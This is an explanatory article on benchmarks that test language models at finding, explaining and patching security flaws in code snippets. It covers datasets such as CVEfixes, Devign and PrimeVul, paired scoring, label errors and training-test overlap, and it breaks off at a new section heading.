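# Benchmarks that test language models on finding, debugging and patching security flaws in code snippets

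## What do these benchmarks test, and how is a test item made?

Vulnerability benchmarks are standard sets of questions about the security of program code. For each question, or item, a language model is given a short piece of code (a snippet, usually one function) and must say whether it contains a security flaw, where the flaw is, what test would expose it, or how to rewrite the code safely. Each item comes with the benchmark's own answer, called the label, so researchers can test many models on the same items and compare their scores. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 291 benchmarks for all kinds of programming work and groups the security ones under "vulnerability management", the industry term for routinely finding and removing flaws.

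### Flaws and their catalogues

A vulnerability is a defect in code that an attacker could use to break a program's security. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, reproduces the official definition, which describes a weakness that harms "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" when exploited. This means that secrets leak, someone alters data without permission, or a service stops working.

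These benchmarks take most of their vocabulary from two public catalogues. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the American non-profit MITRE started in 1999, gives each flaw in particular versions of a product its own identifier. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE created in 2006, lists kinds of mistake, such as "out-of-bounds write", and has nearly 1,000 software entries. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one kind of mistake in CWE can be the root cause of many flaws in CVE, because different programmers make the same mistake in different products.

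MITRE uses "weakness" to mean a general type of developer error, regardless of context, that may have no bearing on security. A weakness can become a vulnerability when it is in deployed software where an attacker may be able to reach it. This distinction matters for snippet tests because a ten-line snippet can show the error but often doesn't show who can reach it.

NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds information to CVE records. According to NIST, its staff read the public references for a flaw and assign it a type from a subset of the CWE list. Many benchmarks take their flaw-type labels from this database.

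### A ten-line example

The C function below contains a "classic buffer overflow" and follows an example in *CWE-120*, MITRE's entry for that flaw.

```c
void greet(const char *name)
{
    char buf[24];

    if (name == NULL) {
        return;
    }
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The function sets aside 24 bytes of memory, copies a name into them and prints a greeting. The flaw is the call to `strcpy` on the eighth line, which copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a C string, without checking how much room there is. A name of 23 characters fits, with one byte left for the zero. A longer name overwrites the memory that follows, which generally crashes the program and can sometimes give an attacker control of it.

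The repair changes that one line:

```c
    snprintf(buf, sizeof buf, "%s", name);
```

`snprintf` writes at most 24 bytes, including the closing zero, and cuts a long name short. Many programmers would replace the dangerous call with `strncpy(buf, name, sizeof buf)`, which can still leave a bug in the function. `strncpy` also stops at 24 bytes, but if the name fills the buffer, it leaves out the closing zero and the print statement then reads past the end. MITRE recommends bounded copy functions and warns about this problem.

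Buffer overflows are an old mistake, but they were still in MITRE's 2025 ranking of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. The closely related out-of-bounds write came fifth.

### From security work to test questions

NIST's *Creating a Program to Manage Security Patches and Vulnerabilities* sets out a routine for organisations that run software: watch for announcements of flaws, rank them by risk, test the patches, install them, and check that the installation worked. Software developers follow a similar cycle. They find a flaw, confirm that it is real, rank it, fix it and verify the fix. Benchmarks split this cycle into separate tasks.

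| Step | Benchmark task | What it looks like for `greet` |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detection: say whether the code is vulnerable, and sometimes where and of what kind | "Vulnerable, line 8, CWE-120" |
| Confirm | Test writing: produce a test that fails on the flawed code and passes on the repaired code | Call `greet` with a 40-character name under a memory checker |
| Rank | Severity prediction, seldom part of a snippet test | Estimate how much harm the overflow could do |
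| Fix | Patching: rewrite the code | Replace line 8 |
| Verify | Usually the benchmark's own job, through an automatic check (the oracle) | Run the tests on the model's version |

Comprehension has no row of its own because every step needs it. Some benchmarks test it directly, with questions about what a piece of code does: what is the longest name that `greet` can handle safely? (The answer is 23 characters.)

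Detection and patching have had most of the attention, and Hu and colleagues divide vulnerability management into just these two activities. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection and Repair*, define both formally in the usual way. In detection, the input is a function X and the output is a label Y, which is 1 for vulnerable and 0 for not vulnerable. In repair, their term for patching, the input is a vulnerable snippet X and the output Y is new code. A program can check a detection label instantly, but repair is harder to score because a flawed function may have many correct repairs, and the benchmark has to recognise all of them.

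### Making an item from a fix commit

Open-source projects keep a public history of their changes, each of which is called a commit. A commit that repairs a flaw (a fix commit) provides most of a test item, because the history preserves the code before and after the repair.

*CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) automated the collection of security fixes. Its tool downloads every CVE record from the NVD and drops those with no link to a fix. For the rest, it copies the project's repository, goes to the linked commit, and extracts each changed file and function as it stood before and after the fix. It then adds the CWE type and severity score from the CVE record. The first release, in June 2021, held 5,365 CVEs from 1,754 projects, with 5,495 fix commits and 180 CWE types. A full run took up to 15 hours.

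Suppose `greet` had gone through this process. Someone reports the overflow, it gets a CVE number, and the developers commit the new line 8. A benchmark builder labels the old ten lines "vulnerable" and the new ten lines "repaired", and copies CWE-120 from the record. The builder discards the functions that call `greet`, the rest of the file and the build instructions. (CVEfixes itself keeps the whole of each changed file, so the discarding happens when a builder picks out single functions.) The model gets only the ten lines and a question, and a serious objection to the whole design is that ten lines may not be enough for anyone to answer it.

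The method also treats all the code that developers changed in a fix as vulnerable, though they often changed other code too. In CVEfixes, the publishing system GeniXCMS accounts for 14,235 of the 50,322 recorded functions, the most of any project, but it is not among the ten projects with the most CVEs or the most fix commits. Those functions were probably not all vulnerable, and mislabelled items are a known problem with the method.

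A set of test items also needs safe code. One source is the repaired version of each vulnerable function. In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) instead used functions that developers had changed for reasons other than fixing a vulnerability. They searched the histories of four large C projects (the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg) for commits whose messages contained security-related keywords. Security specialists then spent about 600 hours sorting the resulting 48,687 commits by hand into 23,355 that fixed a vulnerability and 25,332 that did not. The vulnerable functions came from the code just before a fix.

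The source of the safe items affects how hard the test is. When they come from unrelated commits, a model might do well by noticing that flawed functions tend to be longer or to handle memory. Those clues help little when the safe item is the same function with one line changed.

### Hand-written and generated items

`greet` is a hand-written item. Its author put the flaw in, so they know exactly where it is, and they can make sure that the code compiles and has no other flaws. They can also change one detail at a time, such as the buffer size, and check whether a model's answer changes accordingly. But writing items by hand is slow, and the results are smaller and tidier than most real functions.

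Templates can produce test items in large numbers. A generator starts from a known pattern, such as an unchecked copy, and produces many variants, each with a correct counterpart. The best-known collection of this kind is the Juliet test suite, which Hu and colleagues list at about 106,000 cases in C, C++ and Java. They list the OWASP Benchmark, a Java collection from a web security non-profit, at about 21,000. The labels in both are right because each case is built to be either flawed or correct. But Bhandari and colleagues point out that Juliet's makers built it to check static analysis tools (programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it), and that other researchers have found its flaws not very diverse and often unlike those in real software. Artificial code can also reveal its own label. Zhou, Siow and colleagues complained that some earlier training data had the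 words "good" and "bad" in the code itself.

Items from fix commits contain real code and mostly real flaws, including the awkward details that a template leaves out. But the builder can't be certain that the labels are correct, and often can't run the code, because a function cut out of its project may lack the parts it needs to compile. Real code is also public, so a model may have seen both the flaw and its fix during training.

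A newer source is code written by language models. Hu and colleagues describe FormAI, a set of 112,000 C programs generated by GPT-3.5. A formal verification tool labeled the programs by looking for cases in which they break a stated rule. The programs compile and vary more than template code does, but it is less clear whether they contain the mistakes that people make.

### The basic measures

Suppose a detection test has 200 items: 100 flawed functions like `greet` and a repaired version of each. A model calls 80 of the flawed functions and 30 of the repaired ones vulnerable.

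Recall is the share of flawed items the model catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items it wrongly calls vulnerable, here 30%. Precision is the share of items it calls vulnerable that are actually flawed, here 80 out of 110, or 73%. Two common summary figures are accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right (150 of 200, or 75%), and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (76%).

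Precision depends on something the other two rates do not, namely how common flaws are in the test. If p is the share of flawed items, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

With p at one half, as above, this gives a precision of 73%. In most code, the share of flawed functions is lower. Bhandari and colleagues note that static analysis tools had marked only 6.8% of functions as vulnerable in the Draper dataset, which contains 1.27 million functions from open-source C and C++ projects. At that rate, the same model would correctly flag about 54 of every 1,000 functions and wrongly flag 280, for a precision of 16%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test items are flawed.

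Patching and test writing need a different measure because the answer is code. The usual one is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes the benchmark's check. If a model writes ten separate patches for `greet` and seven pass, `greet` scores 0.7, and the benchmark's score is the average over all its items. A weak check can pass code that still has the flaw. For example, if the only test calls `greet` with a five-letter name, the original, unpatched function passes too.

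### From trained classifiers to agents

The first large datasets were built to train classifiers, small specialised programs that only sort functions into vulnerable and safe. Zhou, Siow and colleagues built the Devign dataset for a neural network that reads a function as a graph of its parts. Big-Vul followed in 2020, with C and C++ code changes linked to CVE entries from 2002 to 2019. *MegaVul* (2024) later collected the same kind of data using links to 28 code-hosting sites, and reports that Big-Vul contains incomplete and wrongly merged functions. Lu, Huang and colleagues turned the Devign data into a standard test in *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of ten programming tasks. They shuffled its 27,318 functions, which come from QEMU and FFmpeg, and set aside 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the test. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each function was vulnerable.

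For some years researchers answered this yes-or-no question with small language models that they fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples. Zhou, Cao and colleagues reviewed 58 papers that appeared up to March 2024 and found that 73% of the detection studies used this approach. The most popular model, CodeBERT, has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Only 17% of the studies relied on prompting, in which a researcher asks a general model such as GPT-4 the question in words, without changing its parameters. With prompting, a benchmark no longer had to supply training data, so a few hundred careful items could replace a hundred thousand rough ones, and the question no longer had to be yes or no.

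The latest change is in what the model may do before it answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, distinguish tests with a single reply, tests with rounds of feedback, and tests for agents, which are models that plan their own steps and use tools to explore a project. A benchmark for agents has to supply a program that runs, not just separate functions. One example in the survey by Hu and colleagues is CVE-Bench, which pairs 509 CVEs from 120 repositories with an environment for testing repairs. The older format is still in use. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of hidden weaknesses in code models themselves, uses Devign for its defect detection task.

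## How are models asked to find a flaw in a snippet, and how are the answers scored?

The simplest way to test detection is to show a model a function such as `greet` and ask whether it is vulnerable. Many benchmarks use only this question. But a model can answer correctly by luck or for a bad reason, so researchers have developed harder questions and stricter scoring for the yes-or-no question.

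### Yes or no

In *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (December 2023), Ullah, Han and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, on SecLLMHolmes, a benchmark of 228 pieces of code. They wrote 48 of these by hand, with three flawed programs of increasing difficulty for each of eight CWE types and a repaired version of each program. Another 30 come from 15 CVEs that became public in 2023, after the models' training data ended. The other 150 are variants with small edits, such as extra spaces or a renamed function.

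Each prompt named one type of flaw and asked whether the snippet contained it. The researchers tried 17 kinds of prompt. Some told the model it was a security expert, and some asked it to think step by step. Their software extracted the yes-or-no answer from each response and compared the model's explanation with a human-written one.

None of the eight models did well. All of them often called repaired code vulnerable, and each changed at least one answer when the researchers repeated a test. When a model did find the flaw, its explanation was often wrong. Trivial edits, such as renaming a variable or adding library functions, led even PaLM 2 and GPT-4 to wrong answers in 17% to 26% of cases. Those models are long out of date, but in 2026 small models still flagged a repaired function from the FreeBSD operating system as vulnerable.

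Zibaeirad and Vieira (2024), in *VulnLLMEval*, measured that habit on real code. They took 307 flaws from the history of the Linux kernel and showed ten open models all the code that each fix had changed, before and after the repair. The flawed versions averaged 202 lines. Across the ten models, 66.5% of the verdicts on flawed code were right, but only 33.2% of those on repaired code were. The other 66.8% wrongly reported a flaw. Because the models reported flaws about equally often in both versions, their verdicts did not help distinguish flawed code from repaired code.

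Naming the suspected flaw didn't help. When the prompt gave its CVE number and CWE type, the models were right on 57.9% of the flawed code and 40.1% of the repaired code, a slightly worse average than without this information.

### Scoring in pairs

A benchmark can expose this habit by including the vulnerable and repaired versions of each function and scoring the model's two verdicts together. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, did this with PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions that they merged and cleaned from older collections. It has 5,480 such pairs, and the two functions in each pair share at least 80% of their text.

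A pair can come out in four ways:

- both verdicts are right
- the model calls both functions vulnerable
- the model calls both functions safe
- the verdicts are reversed, so that the flawed function passes and the repaired one gets the blame

Only a pair with both verdicts right earns credit.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and a model answers "vulnerable" every time. It catches all 100 flawed functions, so its recall is 100%. It is right on 100 of 200 functions, so its accuracy is 50%. Its F1 is 67%, but it gets no pair right. A model that flips a coin for each function also has an accuracy of 50%, but it gets 25% of the pairs right, because both flips are right a quarter of the time.

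A score below 25% doesn't have to mean that a model is worse at spotting flaws than a coin flip, because a model can also score this low by guessing one answer more often than the other. If a model ignores the code and says "vulnerable" with probability q, it gets q × (1 − q) of the pairs right on average. This is 25% when q is 50%, but only 9% when q is 90%.

The reversed pairs help to separate bias from ignorance. The share of flawed functions that a model flags is (both right + both vulnerable). The share of repaired functions that it flags is (both vulnerable + reversed). Subtracting one from the other gives

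recall − false positive rate = both right − reversed.

If a model guesses, the two terms on the right are equal on average, even if it guesses one answer much more often than the other. Accuracy on the pairs is 50% plus half of this difference.

When Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it labeled both functions correctly in 12.9% of PrimeVul's test pairs. Their random-guess run got 22.7%, and they concluded that the model did no better than guessing. But GPT-4 got both labels backwards in only 8.3% of the pairs, 4.6 points less than its share of correct pairs, so its accuracy on individual functions was about 52%. It could tell the versions apart slightly better than chance, but it called both functions vulnerable in 54% of the pairs, which earned no credit.

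Models the researchers fine-tuned on PrimeVul erred in the other direction. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 called both functions safe in 88% of the pairs and got 2.3% of the pairs right. Safe functions outnumbered vulnerable ones by about 32 to 1 in its training data.

### When flaws are rare

Half of the functions in a paired test are flawed, a much larger share than in real code. As the precision formula above shows, a detector's alarms are less likely to be correct when flaws are rarer. PrimeVul's full collection has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, so about 3% are vulnerable. The share in a typical project is probably lower still, because PrimeVul takes its benign functions from the same commits that fixed the flaws.

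A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would be far better than anything described so far. On PrimeVul's collection, it would catch about 6,271 of the vulnerable functions but also flag 22,880 benign ones. Its precision would be 21.5% (6,271 out of 29,151), so a developer would read nearly four false alarms for every real flaw. For even half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 2.7%.

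Accuracy is a misleading score when few of the functions tested are vulnerable. StarCoder2 reached 97.0% accuracy on the full PrimeVul test set, which has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, but labeling every function benign would score 97.3%.

Ding and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Vulnerability Detection Score. They adjust a detector until it flags no more than 0.5% of the safe functions, then measure the share of flaws it misses, so a lower score is better. The best of the five open models they fine-tuned on PrimeVul missed 89%. The detector must give each function a risk score so that there is a threshold to adjust, which means the measure can't be used on a chatbot that answers only yes or no.

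The false positive rate from a paired test doesn't apply to this calculation because it is measured on repaired functions that look almost exactly like flawed ones. Ordinary safe functions should be easier for a model to recognize as safe.

### Naming the type and pointing to the line

A model that answers "vulnerable" for `greet` may have misidentified the flaw, so a benchmark can also ask what the flaw is and where it is. *VulDetectBench* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave 17 models five tasks of this sort on C and C++ code, some of it artificial and some from real projects such as OpenSSL and Wireshark.

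| Task | Items | What the model must return | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | 1,000 | YES or NO | 85.0% accuracy (ERNIE 4.0) |
| 2. Type | 500 | One of five options | 93.0% of points (GPT-4) |
| 3. Key objects and functions | 100 | The variables and calls involved in the flaw | 30.3% recall (Mixtral 8x22B) |
| 4. Root cause | 100 | The code where the mistake lies | 28.0% line overlap (ERNIE 4.0) |
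| 5. Trigger point | 100 | The code where the flaw takes effect | 18.9% line overlap (Gemini Pro) |

For `greet`, a good answer to the third task would be `buf`, `name` and `strcpy`. The answer to both the fourth and fifth tasks would be line 8, but in longer code the two answers can be far apart. A program might release memory on one line and wrongly use it fifty lines later. A developer needs the first line to write the repair and the second to understand the crash. The last three tasks use the same 100 items, all from real projects, so researchers can see how far a model gets with each item.

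The second task, picking the flaw's type from a short list, is easier than deciding whether there is a flaw at all. The five options are the correct CWE type, a broader category that contains it, two unrelated types and "no vulnerability". The correct type earns a full point and the broader category half a point, so blind guessing would earn 30% on average. GPT-4 scored much higher on this task than on the yes-or-no task, where its accuracy was 71%.

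Naming the flaw unaided is much harder. Zibaeirad and Vieira asked ten models to list the five most likely CWE types for each piece of flawed kernel code. The best model, Llama 3 70B, listed the right type for 22% of the items. The best result for giving the exact CVE number was 8%, though that question mostly tests memory.

Liu and colleagues took the drop after the second task as a sign that models judge code by its general features and don't understand how the flaw works. That probably explains part of the drop, but the prompts for the last three tasks also required bare code in a set format, and several models scored exactly zero on the last two. One of them was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version on all five tasks. A model nearly nine times the size is unlikely to understand less about memory errors, so some of these scores probably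 come from trouble following the instructions.

### Choosing the safer of two versions

Another way to use a pair is to show both versions at once. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) showed 14 models a function from before and after a security fix, in random order, and had them answer only "A" or "B". The test used 500 functions in C or C++ and 500 in Java, all from MegaVul. The score is the share of pairs in which a model picks the secure version, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

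The researchers ran the test twice, with different prompts. The first asked the model to pick the most secure version. The second asked only which version the model preferred, without mentioning security, to see what it would choose by default.

Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.89. On C and C++ code without the security hint, the top four models were GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, in that order, with scores between 0.85 and 0.88. With 500 items, scores this high can vary by about 0.03 in either direction by chance, so the differences among these four may not be real. Mistral Large came last with 0.480, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The hint raised the average only from 0.756 to 0.777, and it lowered the score of Codestral, a model specialised for programming, from 0.680 to 0.608.

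These scores look far better than the paired results on PrimeVul, but the question is easier. A model choosing between two versions only has to rank them correctly, while a model judging each one separately also needs a threshold that falls between its two risk estimates. Suppose a model puts the risk at 80% for the flawed function and 70% for the repaired one. It picks the right version when asked to choose, but if its threshold is 50%, it calls both functions vulnerable when asked about each separately and gets no credit.

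Seeing both versions also partly reveals the answer. In one of the benchmark's examples, from the network software MiniUPnP, the fix adds one condition, `src != NULL`. Many security fixes add a check of this kind, so a model could do well by always choosing the more cautious-looking code. Damie and colleagues report only random guessing as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of a score of 0.87 this shortcut could explain.

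They defend the format as a minimum requirement because a model that can't recognise the secure version is unlikely to write one. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't write secure code than a high score is that it can.

### Following data through the code

Some researchers have tried to directly test the understanding behind a model's verdict. In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generated 9,401 multiple-choice questions from the artificial C code in the Juliet suite. The questions cover 82 CWE types.

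About half of the question types concern the structure of the code. An example is whether changing `name` in `greet` would affect the call to `printf`. It would in two ways, because `strcpy` copies the name into `buf`, which `printf` then prints, and the check on line 5 determines whether `printf` runs. The benchmark has separate answers for an effect through data, an effect through the order of execution, both and neither. Questions get harder as the number of steps between the two places in the code grows.

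Other questions are about altered code. For example, if the condition on line 5 were always true, `greet` would return immediately, without overflowing or producing a greeting. The correct answer would be that the function is safe but no longer works. The model also has to choose the change that removes a flaw without breaking the function, and identify the type of flaw in a variant.

Li and colleagues tested 11 models, all now old. Llama 3.1 405B did best on structure with 68.6%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with 62.9%. On altered code, no model averaged more than 32% without worked examples in the prompt. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The researchers concluded that the models matched patterns and did not reason about the code.

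Li and colleagues limited each reply to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is enough to give a letter but not to work through the code. They also left out OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason at length before answering, because it was expensive and slow. Some scores also changed in odd ways. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo's score on choosing a safe change fell from 31% to 1.5%, which looks more like confusion about the format than a loss of understanding.

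The benchmark also asks models whether the original Juliet functions are vulnerable. Two versions of CodeLlama and one of CodeQwen labeled every function vulnerable, like the model in the arithmetic above, and scored exactly 50% accuracy.

### Explaining the root cause

In the most demanding format, the model writes a report explaining the flaw. These reports are hard to score because a plausible one can name the correct function and even the correct type of flaw, yet describe a different problem.

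*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example from a program that reads newsgroups. One function calls a helper to allocate memory. If the requested size is zero, the helper returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, and the function later tries to use it. The developers fixed this flaw. The same function might also use a second, unrelated pointer that is null. A model that reports only the second problem has the right function and the right CWE type, so most scoring methods would credit it with finding the first flaw, which it missed.

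ChainVul contains 1,000 real flaws, each with what Sun and colleagues call a root cause chain. The chain lists the statements necessary for the flaw, along with conditions for where the bad value comes from, how it travels and where it does harm. For `greet`, the chain would start with a name of unlimited length from the caller and end at `strcpy`, which copies it into 24 bytes. A report counts only if it cites every necessary statement and agrees with every condition.

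The model also has to report on the repaired version. It gets credit for the pair if it describes the target flaw in the old code and doesn't describe it in the new code. This is more lenient than PrimeVul's rule in one respect, because the model doesn't lose credit for reporting a different flaw in the repaired version. That seems fair, since real code may well contain a second, unlabeled flaw.

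This benchmark's scores are uncertain because language models both extract the chains and judge the reports. GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the chains with the help of a program analysis tool. Human experts checked 100 of them and found that the conditions were right in 98, but that the chains contained only 88% of the key statements on average. GPT-5.5 judges whether a report matches its chain. On 400 reports, it agreed with human experts 66% to 78% of the time, depending on which model had written the report. Accepting every report as correct would have matched the experts' judgement only 35% to 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 is clearly better than that, but it still misjudges roughly one report in four. On the 100 flaws that the experts checked, these mistakes didn't change the ranking of the four models tested.

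GPT-5.5 came first in that ranking. The others were Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Sun and colleagues ran both with and without a reasoning step. They also tested whether models do better working as agents than answering in a single reply, using the same relevant code for both. The agent software raised paired accuracy by 15.0% for DeepSeek without reasoning but made GPT-5.5's results slightly worse. The stronger model apparently already got what it could from the code in a single reply.

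### Paired scores in 2026

Researchers still use PrimeVul's pairs, so recent models can be compared with GPT-4. In October 2026, *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) tested several detection methods on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

One of the methods, VulTriage, calls the model three times per function. It looks up descriptions of likely weakness types, has the model describe how data and control move through the function, and then asks for a verdict. Lbath and Amini's own method, REVA, gives the model the function and some facts about the surrounding project but doesn't ask it for an answer. Instead, a small classifier trained on labelled functions turns the model's internal activity into a risk score.

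The table compares their best single-model results for the two methods with those of Ding and colleagues and with the two kinds of guessing. For VulTriage and REVA, the two middle columns were calculated from the published false positive rates. The test set shrank from 564 pairs to 435 by 2026, so small differences between results from different years mean little.

| Method | Both right | Both "vulnerable" | Both "safe" | Reversed | Accuracy |
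|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned (2024) | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4, step by step (2024) | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 52.3% |
| VulTriage on GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 26.0% | 38.4% | 28.0% | 7.6% | 59.2% |
| REVA on GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 22.3% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 2.3% | 60.0% |

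VulTriage got 26.0% of the pairs right, twice GPT-4's score. Coin flips would get 25% right but would also reverse 25%, whereas VulTriage reversed only 7.6%, so its verdicts aren't random. REVA got fewer pairs right but reversed hardly any, and it took about a second per function, compared with six minutes for VulTriage. Both methods gave the same verdict to both functions in at least about two thirds of the pairs.

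Most of this progress seems to come from the method rather than newer models. When Lbath and Amini gave the same three models the same information as REVA but asked only for a yes or no, accuracy was barely above chance, 7.4 to 8.7 points below REVA's. The choice of model matters too. With Qwen3.8-27B in place of GLM-5.3-Flash, VulTriage flagged 75% of the repaired functions and got only 16.1% of the pairs right.

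Some published figures are higher. VulTriage's developers reported 33.8% with GPT-4o, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce it. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with six detectors, including VulTriage, that look up knowledge about vulnerabilities before answering. When they compared such detectors on PrimeVul's pairs using open-weight models, the detectors did not match their published performance, and results depended heavily on the model.

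Kaniewski and colleagues also tested whether the detectors failed because they retrieved the wrong information. In one experiment, they supplied the ideal background knowledge directly. Paired accuracy was still only 0.51, meaning the model misjudged at least one function in about half of the pairs.

Both of these studies ran only open-weight models, so their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest closed models would do. TOSSS includes closed models from different generations, but its question is easier. On C and C++ code without the security hint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the secure version 75.2% of the time, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 80.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 86.4%, but Opus is Anthropic's larger model line, so that gain isn't due only to its being newer.

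## Are the labels right, and have the models seen the answers before?

If a benchmark's label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as a mistake. Researchers have found many wrong labels in the popular datasets. A model may also give a correct verdict only because it memorized the answer during training, and this effect is harder to measure.

### Functions that were never vulnerable

Suppose the developers of `greet` fix the overflow and also make the function return an error when a name is too long. They then change the three functions that call `greet` to check for the error, and tidy the spacing in a fifth function. A simple collection tool labels the old versions of all five functions vulnerable because the security fix changed them, even though only `greet` had the flaw.

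To find out how often this happens, Ding and colleagues drew 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets. Three of the researchers read the code, the commit message, the CVE record and any developer discussion, and usually decided by majority vote whether each label was correct. For four older datasets with automatic labels, the team used figures from an earlier audit by Chen and colleagues, who built DiverseVul.

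| Dataset | Labelling | "Vulnerable" labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | By hand | 94% |
| PrimeVul, CVE description rule | Automatic | 92% |
| PrimeVul, single-function rule | Automatic | 86% |
| DiverseVul | Automatic | 60% |
| CVEfixes | Automatic | 51.7% |
| CrossVul | Automatic | 47.8% |
| VulnPatchPairs | Taken from Devign | 36% |
| Big-Vul | Automatic | 25% |
| CodeXGLUE (Devign) | Commits by hand, functions automatically | 24% |

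Specialists spent 600 hours sorting Devign's commits, yet Ding and colleagues found that 58% of the sampled functions had nothing to do with security. In another 18%, the flaw was spread across several functions, so no single one was vulnerable by itself.

Other audits of the same data found more of the labels correct. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, checked 100 of its vulnerable functions and judged 68 labels correct and 23 wrong, with 9 undecided after ten minutes each. Croft and colleagues found 80% correct. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap largely to their stricter rule, under which a function must be a security risk on its own. But counting the spread-out flaws as correct would raise their figure only to 42%, so the auditors must also have disagreed about which commits fixed a security problem at all.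 Small samples add to the uncertainty. VulnPatchPairs takes its vulnerable functions from Devign, yet a second sample of 50 gave 36% correct.

PrimeVul avoids most of these errors by discarding doubtful cases. Its first rule labels a function vulnerable only if a security commit changed no other function. Its second rule accepts a function if the flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. In a check of 50 functions per rule, 86% of the labels were correct under the first rule and 92% under the second, a difference that could be chance. Both rules favour flaws that developers fixed in one place, so PrimeVul probably underrepresents flaws that involve several functions.

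Labels for the type of flaw are less reliable. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared the CWE types in three datasets with those in the national database as of December 2024. The types matched for 75% of PrimeVul's samples, 71% of Big-Vul's and 43% of DiverseVul's. Some of the datasets' types were out of date. The mismatches make scores for naming the type of flaw hard to trust, but they don't affect tests of whether code is flawed at all.

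Wrong labels also limit what a perfect detector could score on a paired test. If neither function in a pair has the flaw, a perfect detector calls both safe and gets no credit for the pair, though it is right on one function of the two. If a share *a* of the pairs have correct labels, then

- highest possible share of pairs right = a
- highest possible accuracy = a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2.

This puts the highest possible score on PrimeVul at roughly 90% of pairs, so wrong labels can't explain the models' low paired scores. On VulnPatchPairs, the highest possible accuracy would be 68% by Ding and colleagues' count, or 84% by Risse and Böhme's.

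### Copies, dates and a fall from 68 to 3

A classifier can also score well because its training and test data overlap. Ding and colleagues removed spaces and line breaks from the code and found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes had exact copies in the training data, compared with 12.7% in Big-Vul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. Some functions in Big-Vul appeared twice with opposite labels. PrimeVul removes duplicates by computing a fingerprint of each function without its spacing and keeping one function per fingerprint.

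A dataset with no internal duplicates can still overlap with other datasets. Li, Bui and colleagues found 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities in DiverseVul, which PrimeVul drew on. Anyone who trains on one and tests on the other has to remove the overlap first.

Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split can put some of those functions in the training data and the rest in the test. It can also put a repaired function in the training data and the older, flawed version in the test. PrimeVul therefore sorts its commits by date, trains on the oldest 80%, tunes on the next 10% and tests on the newest 10%, and it keeps all of a commit's functions in the same part.

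How much the split between training and test data matters depends on the model. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) trained small models on Java functions and compared several splits. With a random split, UniXcoder, a 125-million-parameter code model, had an F1 score of 0.446. Its score fell to 0.298 when the test projects were absent from the training data, and to 0.171 when the test flaws were newer than those in the training data. CodeBERT fell from 0.422 to zero on both splits because it labeled every function safe. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B fell from 0.341 to 0.062 on unseen projects but scored 0.335 on newer flaws.

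In the best-known result of this kind, Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on Big-Vul, and it reached an F1 of 68.26% on Big-Vul's test set but 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score only to 18.05%.

Flaws are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1, but the main reason for the lower score is that the model trained on Big-Vul detected a much smaller share of them. On the paired functions, it flagged 77% of Big-Vul's flawed functions and under 2% of PrimeVul's. Exact copies made up only an eighth of Big-Vul's vulnerable test functions, too few to explain a fall that large. The two test sets differ in their labels, dates and mix of code, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

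### Cues that have nothing to do with security

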